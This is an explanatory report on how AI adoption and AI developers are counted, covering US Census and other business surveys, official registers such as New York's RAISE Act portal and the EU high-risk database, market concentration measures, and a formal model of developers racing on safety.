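| Staff use a chatbot without permission | Unclear | No, or "do not know" |
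| A shop's hiring software ranks applicants with AI | Yes | No, if the owner hasn't noticed |
| A firm sells an assistant built on another company's model under its own name, but doesn't use it | No, it is a provider | Probably yes |
| A self-employed translator uses a chatbot for clients | Yes | None, if the survey covers only employers |

The words "under its authority" make it unclear in law whether a firm is the deployer when its staff use AI. A firm that bans chatbots has a good argument that it isn't the deployer when an employee uses one secretly. But many firms have no formal policy. Goldman Sachs surveyed graduates of its training programme for small businesses, and about 74% of the owners who used AI had no formal policy on staff use, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026).

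Surveys can pick up some informal use if they ask about it separately. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that 18% of American firms used AI in a business function, while workers used it for their tasks in 23% of firms. So in at least 5% of firms, workers used AI although the firm reported no use in a business function. The real figure is higher because some of the 18% had no worker use. If firms with only business-function use made up 3% of all firms, 15% had both kinds of use, 8% had only worker use, and 26% had at least one. These figures still leave out use that the respondent didn't know about.

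AI inside bought software is easy to overlook because it may arrive in an update, to the accounting package for example, without anyone at the firm deciding to adopt it. The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026) reports that 54% of the small businesses in Goldman's survey that used AI used features built into existing software. This figure includes only businesses whose owners knew that the features were AI.

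A company that sells an assistant under its own name is a deployer only if its own staff also use it. A survey would probably record both the seller and its customers as AI users, so researchers would need to check each firm's role before using the result as a count of deployers.

### The Census Bureau's survey

The main American source is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. Its sample of 1.2 million businesses is split into six panels, and a different panel receives the questions every two weeks, so each business receives them once every 12 weeks. The survey covers employers outside farming with receipts of at least $1,000, which excludes freelancers with no staff, regardless of how much AI they use.

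Until autumn 2025, the survey asked whether the business had used AI "in producing goods or services" in the last two weeks. A restaurant that wrote its advertisements with AI could reasonably answer no. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* points out that it was also unclear how a software company should answer. In November 2025 the bureau replaced the phrase with "in any of its business functions".

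| Period | What the question asked about | Firms answering yes |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | AI "in producing goods or services" | 3.7% |
| Early 2024 | Same | 4.6% |
| September 2025 | Same | 10% |
| **Question broadened** | | |
| November 2025 | AI "in any of its business functions" | 17.3% |
| Early May 2026 | Same | 19.8% |
| July 2026 | Same | About 22% |
| Early October 2026 | Same | 24.6% |
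| **AI renamed** | | |
| 19 October to 1 November 2026 | "Super Intelligence or SI", formerly AI, in any business function | 24.2% |

The first figure comes from *The Impact of AI on the Workforce*, by Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, and the next two come from the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* (2026), a consultant's chart of Census Bureau data, gives the rates for November 2025 and early October 2026. The May figure comes from the bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

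The rate rose by 7.3 percentage points between September and November 2025. Over the previous year, according to Allen, it had risen by 3.9 points, or about a third of a point a month. At that pace, real growth would account for about 0.7 of the 7.3 points. Almost all the rest probably comes from firms that were already using AI in ways the old question didn't cover.

The rate on the broader question then took almost eleven months to rise by another 7.3 points, or 42%. The comparison is fair because the question stayed the same. Someone who joined the two series would report that adoption had risen by 146% in a year.

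The new wording affected industries differently, so multiplying all the old figures by 1.73, the ratio of 17.3 to 10, doesn't make them comparable with the new ones. Allen finds that the measured rate rose by 47% in professional services and by 159% in manufacturing. Manufacturing went from about 4.7% to 12.2%, but multiplying the old rate by 1.73 would have given only 8.2%. Linking the old and new figures reliably would require asking a random half of the sample the old question and the other half the new one for a few rounds.

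Without such a bridge, the two series should stay separate. The programmer Simon Willison does this well in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026). He draws separate lines for the two questions, leaves a shaded gap between them and labels them as not comparable. He also averages six surveys at a time, which covers each of the six panels once, and never mixes answers to different questions in one average.

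His post also recalls a chart that the investment firm Apollo published in September 2025, which seemed to show large companies giving up AI because their rate of use had fallen from about 14% to 12% over the summer. On the broader question, 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees reported using AI by October 2026. The two questions aren't directly comparable, but the new series rose steadily, so the summer dip was a poor predictor of later AI use.

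### The change to "Super Intelligence"

The series broke again in October 2026, after President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (SI) in their documents. The bureau now asks about SI and explains that this was formerly called AI. The order changes the name but not which technologies federal law covers, according to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* (2026).

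The examples in the question also changed, from general technologies such as machine learning and voice recognition to ones that include generating marketing material and setting prices. The new examples may remind some owners of things they already do.

In the first results after the change, the share of firms answering yes fell slightly, and the share answering "do not know" rose from 9.6% to 13.9%. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* reports that nobody has established whether the new name caused this. Among firms that answered yes or no, the share answering yes rose from 27.2% to 28.1%. A reader could therefore report a small fall or a small rise from the same two surveys. It is better to publish all three answers and start a new line on the chart after the change.

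The published rate of 24.2% counts firms that answered "do not know" as though they don't use AI. If all of those firms did use AI, the rate would be 38.1%, though that is unlikely.

A larger uncertainty comes from firms that never reply. Bonney and colleagues received about 117,000 responses to a longer set of AI questions between November 2025 and February 2026, a response rate of around 10%. With so many responses, random sampling error is only a few tenths of a point. But suppose 18% of the firms that replied used AI, and 25% of those that didn't reply also used it. The true rate would be

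(0.1 × 18%) + (0.9 × 25%) = 24.3%

The bureau can adjust for the size and industry of firms that don't respond, but it can't easily adjust for how much they use AI. Busy firms that use AI heavily may be less likely to fill in the form, but so may owners with no interest in technology, and nobody knows which effect is stronger.

The US has roughly 6 million businesses with employees, so a 24.6% rate of AI use means about 1.5 million businesses use AI. This is the best available starting point for counting American deployers, although it leaves out the self-employed, charities without paid staff and government bodies.

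### Counting firms or workers

Suppose an economy has 100 firms and 1,000 workers. Twenty larger firms have 30 workers each, so 20% of firms employ 60% of workers. The other 80 have five each. Half of the larger firms and a tenth of the smaller ones use AI.

That makes 10 larger and eight small firms, or 18% of all firms. They employ (10 × 30) + (8 × 5) = 340 people, so 34% of workers have an employer that uses AI. The 34% is an employment-weighted rate, in which a firm with 30 workers counts six times as much as one with five.

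The share of workers who use AI themselves is a third figure. If 60% of the 340 do, and 10% of the 660 workers elsewhere use AI on their own initiative, then 204 + 66 = 270 workers use it, or 27%. So 18%, 27% and 34% can all be accurate adoption rates for the same economy.

The gap between the two rates depends on which firms adopt AI. If only the 20 larger firms used it, the rates would be 20% of firms and 60% of workers. If 20 small firms and no others used it, the rates would be 20% of firms and 10% of workers.

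American employment is even more concentrated than in this example. According to Allen, firms with at least 250 employees are 0.9% of all firms but employ 56% of workers, while the 95% of firms with fewer than 50 employees employ 27%. In the Census Bureau's survey, weighting by employment raised the adoption rate from 18% to 32%.

A regulator that has to write to every deployer needs to know how many firms deploy AI. The employment-weighted rate is more useful for studying how many workers an employer's decision about AI could affect, though it includes employees who never use AI themselves.

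### Why the American surveys disagree

Allen's note is the most useful attempt to reconcile the American figures. An earlier review of 16 surveys found rates from about 5% to 40% in mid-2024. Allen compares three surveys from late 2025: the Census Bureau's survey of firms, a survey of individual workers, and the Atlanta Fed's Survey of Business Uncertainty, which asks senior executives and is the source of the 78%.

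He concludes that the biggest cause of disagreement is probably the combination of who is sampled and whether the survey counts firms or people. The executive survey gets 27% of its answers from firms with at least 250 employees, compared with 2% in the Census Bureau's. Large firms are much more likely to use AI.

This must explain part of the gap, but the Census Bureau's results suggest that it explains less than Allen thinks. Weighting by employment raises the bureau's figure from 18% to 32%, still 46 points below the executives' 78%. Applying the bureau's October 2026 rates by firm size to the executive survey's mix of firm sizes gives about 31%. The executive survey's unweighted rate was 69%, even though that survey took place almost a year earlier.

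The questions probably explain much of the remaining difference. The executive survey lists seven categories, including robotics, data processing with machine learning, and "other", and a firm that ticks any of them counts as a user. Someone who would answer no to a general question about AI may recognise an item on the list. When Allen counts only firms that use large language models, the employment-weighted rate falls from 78% to 54%.

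Survey results also depend on who answers. A senior executive may know about projects that the person who fills in a government form does not. Executives may also feel pressure to show that their company is keeping up, which would raise the figure. Allen doubts that secret use by staff still explains much of the difference, since executives already report such high rates.

Surveys of workers disagree less than their headlines suggest. The Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports that 55% of workers had used AI on the job for at least one of 11 tasks. The survey of individuals in Allen's note found 41% four months earlier. But 30% of the Census Bureau's users hadn't used AI in the last week, so the share of all workers who had was

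55% × 0.7 ≈ 39%

The earlier survey's figure for use in the last week was 35%. Daily use was also similar in the two surveys, at about 13% and 12%. Most of the gap between the headline figures disappears when both cover the same reference period, and growth could easily explain the few points that remain.

Surveys of small businesses can produce different AI adoption rates depending on whether trying AI counts as using it. PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring* reports that, in the same group of firms, 88% had used AI, 74% used it at least occasionally, and 44% used it often.

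Other surveys put AI adoption among small businesses at 86% (Goldman Sachs) and 66% (the US Chamber of Commerce, in Texas Border Business' *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses* (2026)). The Census Bureau's rate for firms with one to four employees was 23% in October 2026. Goldman's 2,473 respondents had all completed its business training programme, and owners who seek out training are probably more open to new tools. Goldman's report warns that the results describe these businesses and not all US small firms, but the headline "AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc" omits this limit.

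Adoption can also be high when use is very light. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. It found that 69% of firms actively used AI, but the executives' own use averaged 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the past three years.

### Eurostat, McKinsey and payment data

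Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that 20% of businesses with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% in 2024. Among those with at least 250 employees, the rate was 55%. Eurostat asks businesses about particular technologies, such as software that recognises speech or generates text, rather than about AI in general.

Europe's apparent lead over the US in 2025 therefore depends on which American survey question one uses. The EU's rate was twice the American rate of September 2025 but only slightly above that of November. Eurostat also leaves out firms with fewer than ten employees and the financial sector, which uses AI more than most sectors in the US. The comparison is too rough to show that either side leads.

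The consulting firm McKinsey's surveys give much higher rates because they reach mostly larger organisations. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* reports that McKinsey surveyed 1,993 companies in summer 2025 and found that 62% were at least experimenting with agents. McKinsey classed 39% as experimenting and 23% as scaling an agent system somewhere in the business. Only the 23% had moved beyond trials, and a company could be included in that group for expanding an agent in a single department.

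About four in ten of McKinsey's respondents worked for organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue. McKinsey also weights answers by each country's share of the world economy, so its percentages are not shares of the world's firms or workers. They are more useful for tracking large companies, provided the sample stays similar from year to year. For comparison, 18% of the AI users in Goldman's survey of small businesses, or about 15% of all respondents, used agents.

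Payment data don't depend on questionnaires, so the results don't change when a statistical office rewrites its question. A payment is also firm evidence that a company bought something. Ramp, which provides company cards and expense software, can see which of its customers pay AI suppliers. Its index put the share at a little under half in late 2025, more than twice the Census Bureau's rate.

But payment records miss free accounts, subscriptions that employees buy themselves, and AI that comes with other software. These gaps could be large among small firms, since 73% of the owners who used AI in Goldman's survey paid nothing or less than $100 a month. Payment records can also count a company that forgot to cancel a subscription. Ramp's customers are also unlikely to be typical, because they chose a new financial technology company. Ramp's data are therefore better for spotting a change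 in spending among similar customers than for estimating how many firms in the country use AI.

### What a count of users leaves out

A count of firms using AI treats a bakery that asks a chatbot for slogans the same as a lender that lets AI reject applications. Surveys have begun to separate such cases. Bonney and colleagues report that 57% of firms using AI use it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. The British government's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026) has separate sections on the proportion of staff using AI, how often they use it, and how much businesses spend on it.

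Knowing which business function uses AI still doesn't show which decisions AI affects. "Human resources" could mean writing a job advertisement or choosing whom to interview, and only the second is likely to make a firm the deployer of a high-risk system in Europe. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* raises a similar problem for research on jobs, because the effect on wages depends on what work AI does as well as how many people use it.

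The surveys also seldom record which model a firm relies on. This matters because most prominent agent products rely on the same three model families, so a fault in one of them could affect thousands of firms on the same day. Many of those firms couldn't name the model if asked, because their software supplier chose it and may change it without telling them.

Autonomy is even harder to measure with a yes-or-no question, because one company may have a person approve every payment while another lets its agent pay invoices below $10,000 by itself. A survey could ask for the most consequential action the system can take without approval, which the person in charge of the system should know. For the most sensitive uses, regulators can instead require deployers to publish or file details of each system.

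## What official registers count and what they miss

A business survey uses a sample to estimate how many organisations use AI, whereas every organisation covered by a registration rule must identify itself. Anyone who can see the register can therefore count the entries. That count is complete only if organisations have a duty to file, a definition tells them whether the duty applies, a penalty makes filing worthwhile, and an authority publishes the entries or at least their number.

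A weak penalty for not filing usually leads to an undercount, because some organisations won't bother to file. A vague definition has a similar effect, because organisations that can choose whether a rule applies to them have good reason to decide that it doesn't. If the register isn't published, officials may have a count that nobody else can see.

### New York's register of large frontier developers

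New York will probably produce the first official list of frontier developers. The state opened a registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). Large frontier developers must register by 1 January 2027, when the RAISE Act takes effect. DIGIT, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, runs the portal.

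New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), the section of the law on registration, requires each company to file:

- its identity and every name under which it does business
- the addresses of its main office and any offices in New York
- its owners, which for a private company means everyone with at least 5% now or in the past five years, and for a listed company anyone with at least 50%
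- three contacts who can answer the state's questions.

The business names and owners will help anyone deciding whether two developers belong to the same group. But the law doesn't require the company to name its frontier models or state how much compute it used to train them. DIGIT can ask for more information, but without it the register will show that a company considers itself a large frontier developer but not why.

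DIGIT must publish a list of the companies that have filed, without their contact details. The law sets no date for the first list. Reports from the launch, such as the one in The Paypers, name OpenAI and Anthropic as companies that must register but give no number of registrants. The state doesn't appear to have published an estimate either.

Evidence on compute and revenue in late 2026 suggests that there are three to five large frontier developers, and the list will help test that estimate. If Nvidia, Microsoft or Amazon registers, that would settle whether the company is one of them, which public evidence has not done. If Google or Meta doesn't register, its absence will be harder to interpret, because the company may not have passed 10^26 operations, may read the law differently, or may be late.

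A frontier developer with revenue below $500 million doesn't have to register, even if it has trained one of the world's most capable models. A company whose frontier models have no connection with New York doesn't have to register either. Some Chinese developers may therefore be missing from the register for reasons unrelated to their size.

### Penalties and checks in New York

A company that fails to register can be fined $1,000 a day, after notice and a hearing. A year's delay would cost $365,000, less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company that has to register. The penalty clause applies to anyone who operates a "large frontier model" without a current filing, but the text from the New York State Senate defines only a "frontier model" and a "large frontier developer".

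The Attorney General can seek much larger penalties, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, when a large frontier developer fails to "publish or transmit" a required document. A court might decide that the registration statement is one of those documents. The Paypers reports that a state spokesperson declined to explain how New York would act against companies that don't register.

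Well-known companies will probably register anyway, because the law forbids them to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current filing, and people would notice if they were missing from a published list. The weak penalty matters more for a company that few people suspect of having a frontier model.

Registered companies also share the cost of running the system. If it cost $10 million a year, split equally, four companies would pay $2.5 million each and five would pay $2 million each. Registered companies therefore have a financial reason to report an unregistered rival to the state, although the same charge gives the rival a reason not to register.

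Each company first decides for itself whether the law covers it. A guide in the National Law Review advises developers to write a memorandum recording their computing assumptions, their affiliates' revenue, their links with New York and any exemptions. The memorandum would be excellent evidence for someone checking the register, but the law doesn't require companies to file it.

The state had few people to check such decisions when the portal opened. A September report by local radio station WRFA, *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*, describes DIGIT's first full-time hire. Other department staff were already working on the law, and DIGIT planned to hire more people. The Attorney General announced a separate enforcement unit on 17 November and was still recruiting for it, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE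 Act* (2026).

Companies must renew their filings every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or a frontier model gets a new owner. A company that stops working on frontier models could therefore stay on the list for up to two years unless it tells DIGIT or DIGIT removes it.

### Filings in California

California imposes similar duties on frontier developers through SB 53 but has no register of them. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) lists registration among the requirements New York added. To count developers under SB 53, an outsider has to look for safety frameworks and transparency reports on companies' websites.

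Counting frameworks is the better way to estimate the number of large frontier developers, because each developer must publish one. Transparency reports show which models a company has released, and one company can publish many. Searching for frameworks or reports won't reliably find a company that wrongly believes the law doesn't apply to it.

California's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports, due within 15 days, and large developers' confidential risk summaries, due every three months. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* reported in early 2026 that the office had not yet released its official reporting system and was giving companies contact details to use in the meantime.

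The office therefore learns the names of the large frontier developers that comply. It could publish their number without revealing the contents of any summary, but the law doesn't require this.

Lists based on filings in New York and California are least reliable for smaller frontier developers, which are also the ones outsiders know least about. New York's civil penalties for failing to publish a transparency report or report an incident apply only to large frontier developers. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) describes California's penalty of up to $1 million as also applying only to large frontier developers. A start-up that ignores these duties therefore faces no such fine in either state.

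Incident reports will be no easier to count. From 2028, DIGIT must publish anonymised totals every year. The two states define a critical safety incident so similarly that a developer operating in both may have to report the same event twice, and adding the states' totals would double-count it. New York also accepts reports from the public, so its total could rise because more people know about the portal. To account for this, the law bases the annual figures on incidents that DIGIT has reviewed, but DIGIT can review a report without confirming it.

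### The EU's list of models with systemic risk

The EU's AI Act requires a provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks after one of its general-purpose models passes 10^25 operations of training compute, or after the provider learns that it will. The Commission must publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. The duty to notify has applied since August 2025. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

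This should produce a better count of models than New York's system because the fine is large and the duty applies to providers of any size. But the Commission doesn't appear to have published the list or the number of notifications.

When the list appears, its entries will be models, so anyone counting providers will have to group the models by provider. The number of notifications may differ from the number of models on the list even if every provider complies, because providers can rebut the presumption of systemic risk and the Commission can designate smaller models.

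### China's register of generative AI services

Registers of AI services and uses are older than those of frontier developers, and several have published totals. Since August 2023, China has required generative AI services to file with the Cyberspace Administration, its internet regulator, if they are offered to the public and could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Providers must complete a security assessment first, so filing works much like a licence.

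The Cyberspace Administration reported that 302 services had completed the process by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year. The total reached 346 by the end of March 2025. Another 105 apps and features were on a separate list at the end of 2024. These need only a simpler registration with a local office because they use a model that has already been through the full process.

The main total counts services, and one company can have several. A bank's customer-service model and DeepSeek's best model each add one, so the total isn't a count of Chinese frontier developers. The rule also doesn't apply to AI that a company develops for its own use and doesn't offer to the public.

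China's register probably covers the services within its scope more completely than most other registers do, because a provider that skips the process risks losing access to the Chinese market. But the totals are cumulative. A service that completed the process in 2023 and closed a year later is still counted, so the total can exceed the number of services in operation.

### Government uses in the United States and Britain

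American federal agencies must publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses. They count by "use case", such as sorting veterans' claims or translating documents. An agency that uses the same chatbot for three purposes might list that as one use case or three.

The first consolidated inventory for 2024 listed more than 1,700 AI uses at 37 agencies. A revised version a few weeks later listed more than 2,100. The government's use of AI can't have grown by a fifth in that time, so most of the difference must come from late or corrected entries. The inventory also includes uses that agencies are still developing and some they have retired, so counting the uses in operation means filtering the entries by stage.

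The Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, reported in December 2023 that 20 agencies had listed about 1,200 current and planned AI uses in earlier inventories, but only five had given complete information about each one. In July 2025 it reported that the number of uses reported by 11 agencies had almost doubled, from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024. Generative AI uses at these agencies rose from 32 to 282. Much of that increase is probably real, because few agencies had generative tools to report in 2023. The rise in the overall total is harder to interpret because the reporting instructions changed between the two years.

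The inventory omits much of the government's most sensitive work because intelligence agencies and the Defense Department don't have to publish one. The total therefore describes civilian agencies better than the federal government as a whole.

Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard asks public bodies to publish a record for each tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or interacts directly with the public. The government made the standard mandatory for central departments in February 2024, but only as a matter of policy, and departments that don't comply face no fine. In November 2024 the Guardian reported that the register held only nine records. By January 2025 there were 33, according to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee.

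The register quadrupled in two months because departments published records for tools they already had, after the press and MPs had criticised the delay. A National Audit Office survey in autumn 2023 found that 32 of 87 public bodies already used AI. Some of their tools would have been outside the standard's scope, but the survey still gives a better idea than the register did of how common AI was in government then.

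### The EU's database of high-risk systems

The AI Act also creates a public database of high-risk systems. Providers must register themselves and their systems. Public authorities must register their use of these systems, but most private deployers do not have to. A recruitment tool used by 5,000 companies could therefore appear in the database as one system.

The Omnibus, a package of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. According to a National Law Review article from that month, the new dates are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The first date matters for the database because it applies to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring or lending. The second applies to AI in regulated products such as machinery and medical devices, which the database mostly leaves out. The database will therefore not provide a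 meaningful total before December 2027.

Even then, systems for policing, migration and border control will go into a section that only the authorities can read, and those for critical infrastructure will go into national registers. A public total would need separate figures for both groups to cover all the high-risk systems under the Act.

| Register | One entry is | Total and date | Main gaps |
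|---|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE register | A company | None published by mid-November 2026 | Smaller frontier developers |
| EU list of models with systemic risk | A model | Apparently not yet published | Models the provider hasn't notified |
| China's generative AI register | A service | 346, March 2025 | Internal tools; simpler apps are listed separately |
| US federal inventory | A use at an agency | More than 2,100, for 2024 | Defence and intelligence |
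| UK transparency records | A tool | 33, January 2025 | Tools that departments haven't recorded |
| EU high-risk database | A system, or a public body's use of one | None before December 2027 | Most private deployers |

The Chinese, American and British totals are too old to use as counts for the end of 2026.

### Hiring tools in New York City

A count can go badly wrong when organisations decide for themselves whether a rule applies, as with New York City's Local Law 144. The law, enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Employers must post a summary of the audit on their websites and notify candidates, but they don't have to send anything to the city. There is therefore no central register, and anyone who wants a count has to visit employers'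 websites.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers. They found that 18 employers (4.6%) had posted audit reports and 13 had posted the required notices to candidates.

The other 373 employers may have obeyed the law. Some may not have used automated tools. Others may have used one that the law doesn't cover, because the city's rules apply only if the tool's output replaces human judgement or outweighs everything else in the decision. An employer can say that its managers consider the score alongside other information, and an outsider can't check this from a website. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because the absence of an audit is consistent with both obeying the law and ignoring it.

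The true compliance rate depends on how many of the 391 employers used a covered tool, which nobody knows:

| Employers using a covered tool | Number | Compliance rate if 18 posted audits |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | About 20 | About 90% |
| 20% | About 78 | 23% |
| 60% | About 235 | 8% |

The 18 audits are therefore consistent with anything from almost no compliance with the law to almost full compliance. Asking a random sample of employers how they use hiring software would narrow that range much more than another search for audits.

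The posted audits may not be typical either. An audit compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. American regulators have long treated ratios below 0.8 as a rough warning sign of discrimination. Nearly all the ratios in the audits that Wright and colleagues found were above that level. Most hiring tools may treat groups fairly evenly, or employers with bad results may have chosen not to publish them or stopped using the tool.

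The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement in a report published in December 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had relied mainly on complaints and received only two about these tools in two years. Complaints are a poor way to find violations because few applicants know that software has rejected them. Three-quarters of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made to the city's helpline also didn't reach the right department.

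The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one that wasn't complying. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations. They couldn't confirm these because, like the students, they couldn't always tell whether a company used a covered tool. Still, the gap is so large that the city's low number of violations reflects how it checks more than how well employers comply.

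### Checks for any register

A reader should first find out **who decides that an organisation is covered**. If organisations decide for themselves, the register is more reliable when those that claim an exemption also have to file, because outsiders can then at least see who they are and challenge them. Under the original AI Act, a provider had to register a system on the high-risk list even if it judged that the system posed no significant risk. The Commission proposed dropping this duty in the Omnibus, so anyone using the database should check what the final text requires.

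**Who verifies the entries** also matters, but checking them finds only false or outdated ones. To find missing entries, someone has to investigate organisations that didn't file. New York could do this cheaply for frontier developers, because perhaps only a few dozen companies are known to have enough chips or money for a training run of 10^26 operations. It could write to each one that hasn't registered and ask why. This would be impractical for deployers, so a regulator would have to investigate a random sample.

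A register's total also depends on how entries leave. A register with renewal dates gradually drops companies that have closed or changed their business, while one without them can only grow. Renewal can also cause an undercount if active organisations forget to renew. The best published totals give the number of current entries and how many joined and left during the year.

The number of entries in a register can rise because of more activity, better compliance or both. Suppose 1,000 organisations use a covered tool and 30% register, giving 300 entries. A year later, 1,100 organisations use one and 60% register, giving 660. The register has grown by 120%, while the number of organisations using a covered tool has grown by 10%.

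A register that records when each organisation first used the system can separate late filing from growth. Those dates would show that 300 of the 360 new entries came from organisations that already used the tool the year before, and only 60 from new users. New York's form doesn't have to include the date a developer trained its first frontier model, but outsiders know enough about the main companies to work it out. If the list goes from zero to five names by January 2027, the whole increase will probably come from the new duty to register.

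## Testing governance claims that rest on counts

An accurate count can still be poor evidence for the claim it is used to support. This often happens with claims about how concentrated AI development is, whether competition makes it dangerous, how many companies follow a safety practice, and how often agents misbehave. Depending on the claim, testing it requires market shares, a denominator, or a model of how the actors affect one another, besides the count itself.

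### Concentration

In May 2026 Epoch AI wrote that industry trends pointed to the top laboratories, especially Anthropic and OpenAI, "consolidating the market". A count of developers can't test this, because it gives a company with 40% of the market the same weight as one with 1%. The effective number of developers takes size into account. It is the number of equally large developers that would produce the same concentration:

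effective number = 1 ÷ (sum of the squared shares)

Suppose four developers have 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of a market:

1 ÷ (0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1²) = 1 ÷ 0.30 ≈ 3.3

Ten new firms then enter and take 1% each, all from the leader. The number of developers rises from 4 to 14, but the effective number rises only to

1 ÷ (0.3² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² + 10 × 0.01²) = 1 ÷ 0.231 ≈ 4.3

The whole increase comes from the leader's loss, which cuts its squared share from 0.16 to 0.09. The squared shares of the ten newcomers add up to only 0.001. A report that the number of developers had more than tripled would be true, but it would mislead most readers about how much the market had changed.

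The same calculation works for real developers, using Epoch AI's estimates of computing power. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used about 28% of the five largest American developers' combined compute, Google DeepMind 26%, Anthropic 19%, Meta 16% and xAI 11%. The effective number is 4.5, close to the maximum of five. The estimates are uncertain, and values within their ranges give effective numbers from 3.6 to 4.8.

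Compute is fairly concentrated if the claim is about the leading developers, but widely spread if it is about everyone who uses AI chips. The five used about 6.2 million of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents then running in the world. If thousands of small users shared the rest, the effective number of users would be about 31. If a few large users, none bigger than OpenAI, used the rest, it would be about 10.

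The effective number also depends on whether the shares refer to chips a company owns or chips it uses. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents. Applying that deal alone to the figures for the end of 2025 would lower the effective number of users from 4.5 to 4.3, although there would still be five developers and no chip would change owner.

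"Consolidating" describes a change, so testing the claim requires shares from at least two dates. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute quadrupled in 2025 while the world's total tripled, so OpenAI's share grew by about a third. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic probably grew even faster, but warns that the evidence is too limited to establish a stable trend. The claim therefore has some support from compute shares, but none from the number of developers.

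Epoch AI also calculates that if the gap persisted, two companies that start with a combined 20% of the world's compute and grow a third faster than the total would have about 80% within five years. If each had 40%, the effective number of users would be at most about three, even if thousands of new developers had entered.

The effective number treats the companies as independent, even when they share suppliers. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic both have cloud contracts with Amazon and Google, so a failure at either supplier could affect both developers.

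### Racing

Another common argument is that more developers make a race more dangerous. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) mathematically model several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. They examine three cases that differ in what the teams know about one another, and find that in two of them "adding extra teams strictly increases the dangers".

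The model works as follows:

- There are n teams. Each has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ. A high μ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners.
- Each team chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
- A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins the race.
- The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
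- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e. Here e is enmity: at 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Take the case where no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more than letting a rival win, so the gain is ε × se/μ. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and those wins are now slightly more dangerous, which costs ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

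s = μ ÷ (e × n)

If μ/(en) is more than 1, where n is the number of teams, the teams choose complete safety. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en). With μ and e both at 1, that chance is 50% for two teams and 80% for five.

Enmity and the number of teams appear in this formula only as a product, so five teams with an enmity of 0.4 are as safe as two teams with an enmity of 1. An agreement that builds trust among five developers could therefore reduce the risk as much as three mergers.

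In the other two cases, teams know either their own capability or everyone's. The table gives the chance of disaster that the formulas imply when enmity is 0.5.

| What teams know | μ = 1, two teams | μ = 1, five teams | μ = 5, two teams | μ = 5, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 56% | 72% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 9.7% | 22% |

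Five teams are more dangerous than two when skill matters little, whatever the teams know. When skill matters a lot, the effect of adding teams depends on what they know. If everyone's capability is public, more teams still raise the risk, because the runner-up is usually closer to the leader with five teams than with two, and the leader cuts safety when the runner-up is close.

If teams know only their own capability, five teams are safer than two, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five is less likely to be weak than the best of two. If they know nothing, the risk is zero with either two or five teams, so "strictly" is slightly too strong.

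The model also implies that publishing capability rankings can raise the risk. The risk is at least as high when teams know everyone's capability as when they know nothing, and in most of the table it is much higher. But Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust an agreement would need.

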